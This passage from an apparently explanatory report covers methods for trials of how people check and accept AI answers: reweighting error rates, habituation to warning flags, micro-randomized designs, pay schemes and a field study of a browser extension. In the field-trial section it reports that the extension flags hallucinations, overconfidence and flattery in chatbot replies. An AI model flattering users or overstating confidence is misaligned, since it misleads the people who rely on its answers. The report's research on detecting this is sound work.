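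| Answer | Share in the log | Share in the trial | Accepted | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, no flag | 88.0% | 25% | 97% | 58 seconds |
| Right, flagged | 4.0% | 25% | 70% | 110 seconds |
| Wrong, no flag | 2.4% | 25% | 85% | 62 seconds |
| Wrong, flagged | 5.6% | 25% | 45% | 115 seconds |

Without reweighting, people take 86 seconds per question, 44% more than the 60 seconds of unverified use. With the natural shares, they take about 63 seconds, or 6% more. Accepted wrong answers come to 2.4% × 0.85 + 5.6% × 0.45, or 4.6% of all questions. If people accept 80% of wrong answers under unverified use, the reduction factor is 1.4, compared with 1.2 in the raw data. (These figures leave out wrong answers that people find elsewhere.)

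Reporting results separately for right and wrong AI answers is useful even without reweighting. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 46 that it got right and 76 that it got wrong. One kind of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The average gain across all 122 questions, about 10 points, would have hidden this difference.

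However, reweighting corrects only the mix of right and wrong answers. If people accept 60% of wrong answers when half of all answers are wrong, reweighting can't recover the 80% they might accept when errors are rare. It seems best to add extra errors sparingly and test whether they change how people treat wrong answers. In each arm, half of the participants could see wrong answers at the natural rate of 8%, an average of 1.6 in 20 questions, and the other half could see four in 20. If both halves treat wrong answers alike, the designer can combine them. If they don't, the result should be based on the half with the natural rate, and the trial will need more people.

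The weights are estimated from the test on logged questions, so they have their own margin of error. For example, the 2.4% in the table is based on only 24 wrong answers. The final interval for the reduction factor has to include the uncertainty in the weights.

### Learning and habituation

Most of the display experiments lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show how people change as they get used to a system. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of a chatbot over several sessions. In the first session, people with either of two personalised versions took less of the chatbot's advice than people with the standard one. Advice uptake then rose in all three groups, and one personalised group caught up with the standard group, which a one-session trial would have missed.

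People may also stop responding to flags, which researchers call habituation. A designer can measure this by tracking the share of flags people act on each week. Detecting a fall from 50% to 35% would take about 170 independent flags in each of the two weeks compared. If each person sees eight flags a week, and responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 280 flags from 35 people in each of those weeks.

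Such a fall could have other causes, such as easier questions or better judgement about which flags to ignore. Randomly hiding a few flags each week would help separate these, because the designer could compare how people treat doubtful answers with and without a flag. If the difference shrinks over the weeks, the flags are losing their effect. This is a micro-randomized trial, in which the software repeatedly makes a new random choice for the same person. The software should hide flags only where a mistake would do little harm, and rarely enough that an unflagged answer keeps its usual meaning.

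*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) used this design with students, randomizing each student a median of seven times over five weeks. The students rated the usefulness of only 91 of their 171 practice sessions, so a trial of flags should rely on logged actions rather than ratings.

### Incentives

Pay can change people's behaviour as much as a protocol does. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a bonus and immediate feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected faulty advice. Bo and colleagues paid $1.28 plus a bonus of up to $0.26, which averaged $0.07. People could earn the bonus both for the answer they gave alone and for the one they gave after seeing the advice, and Bo and colleagues note that some may have given two different answers to improve their chances.

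Paying participants a fixed fee with a deduction for each wrong answer comes closer to real use than paying by the hour, which removes the usual reason to hurry, or paying a fixed fee with no deductions, which rewards carelessness. If participants value their time at $12 an hour and a wrong answer would normally waste ten minutes, the deduction should be $2. The fee has to be high enough to cover the deductions, and the payment rules have to be the same in every arm.

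### Field trials

In a field trial, people ask their own questions and have their own reasons to care about the answers. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that flags possible problems in ChatGPT and Claude replies, including hallucinations, overconfidence and flattery. For one week the extension only recorded the problems, and for a second week it also showed them to users. The 45 participants received 3,503 replies in the second week, and the extension flagged 44% of them.

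Nearly all participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the hidden flags and 10.8% of the visible ones, and participants' rates did not differ significantly between the two weeks. They also reported doing less of other kinds of checking while the tool was active, although only one of the five declines was significant. One participant later said that without the tool, they sometimes don't think to check.

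The study had no control group, so other changes between the weeks could have affected the results. For example, conversations about physical health rose from 4.0% to 6.9% of the total. A trial of a protocol should therefore run all arms at the same time.

The researchers also paid people up to $40 to rate the flags, a reason to read them that ordinary users don't have. But the analysis looked only at the next message in the chat, so it would have missed anyone who checked an answer on another website. To measure acceptance, a designer could take a small random sample of people's questions, ask them a day later which answers they had used, and have someone establish the right answers.

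Of the 134 people who met the requirements for the *Safety Nudges* study, 45 installed the extension and completed both weeks. At that rate, a trial would need about 2,900 eligible people to finish with 320 in each of three arms. People who agree to share their conversations may not be typical users, so the designer should compare their questions with those in the ordinary log.
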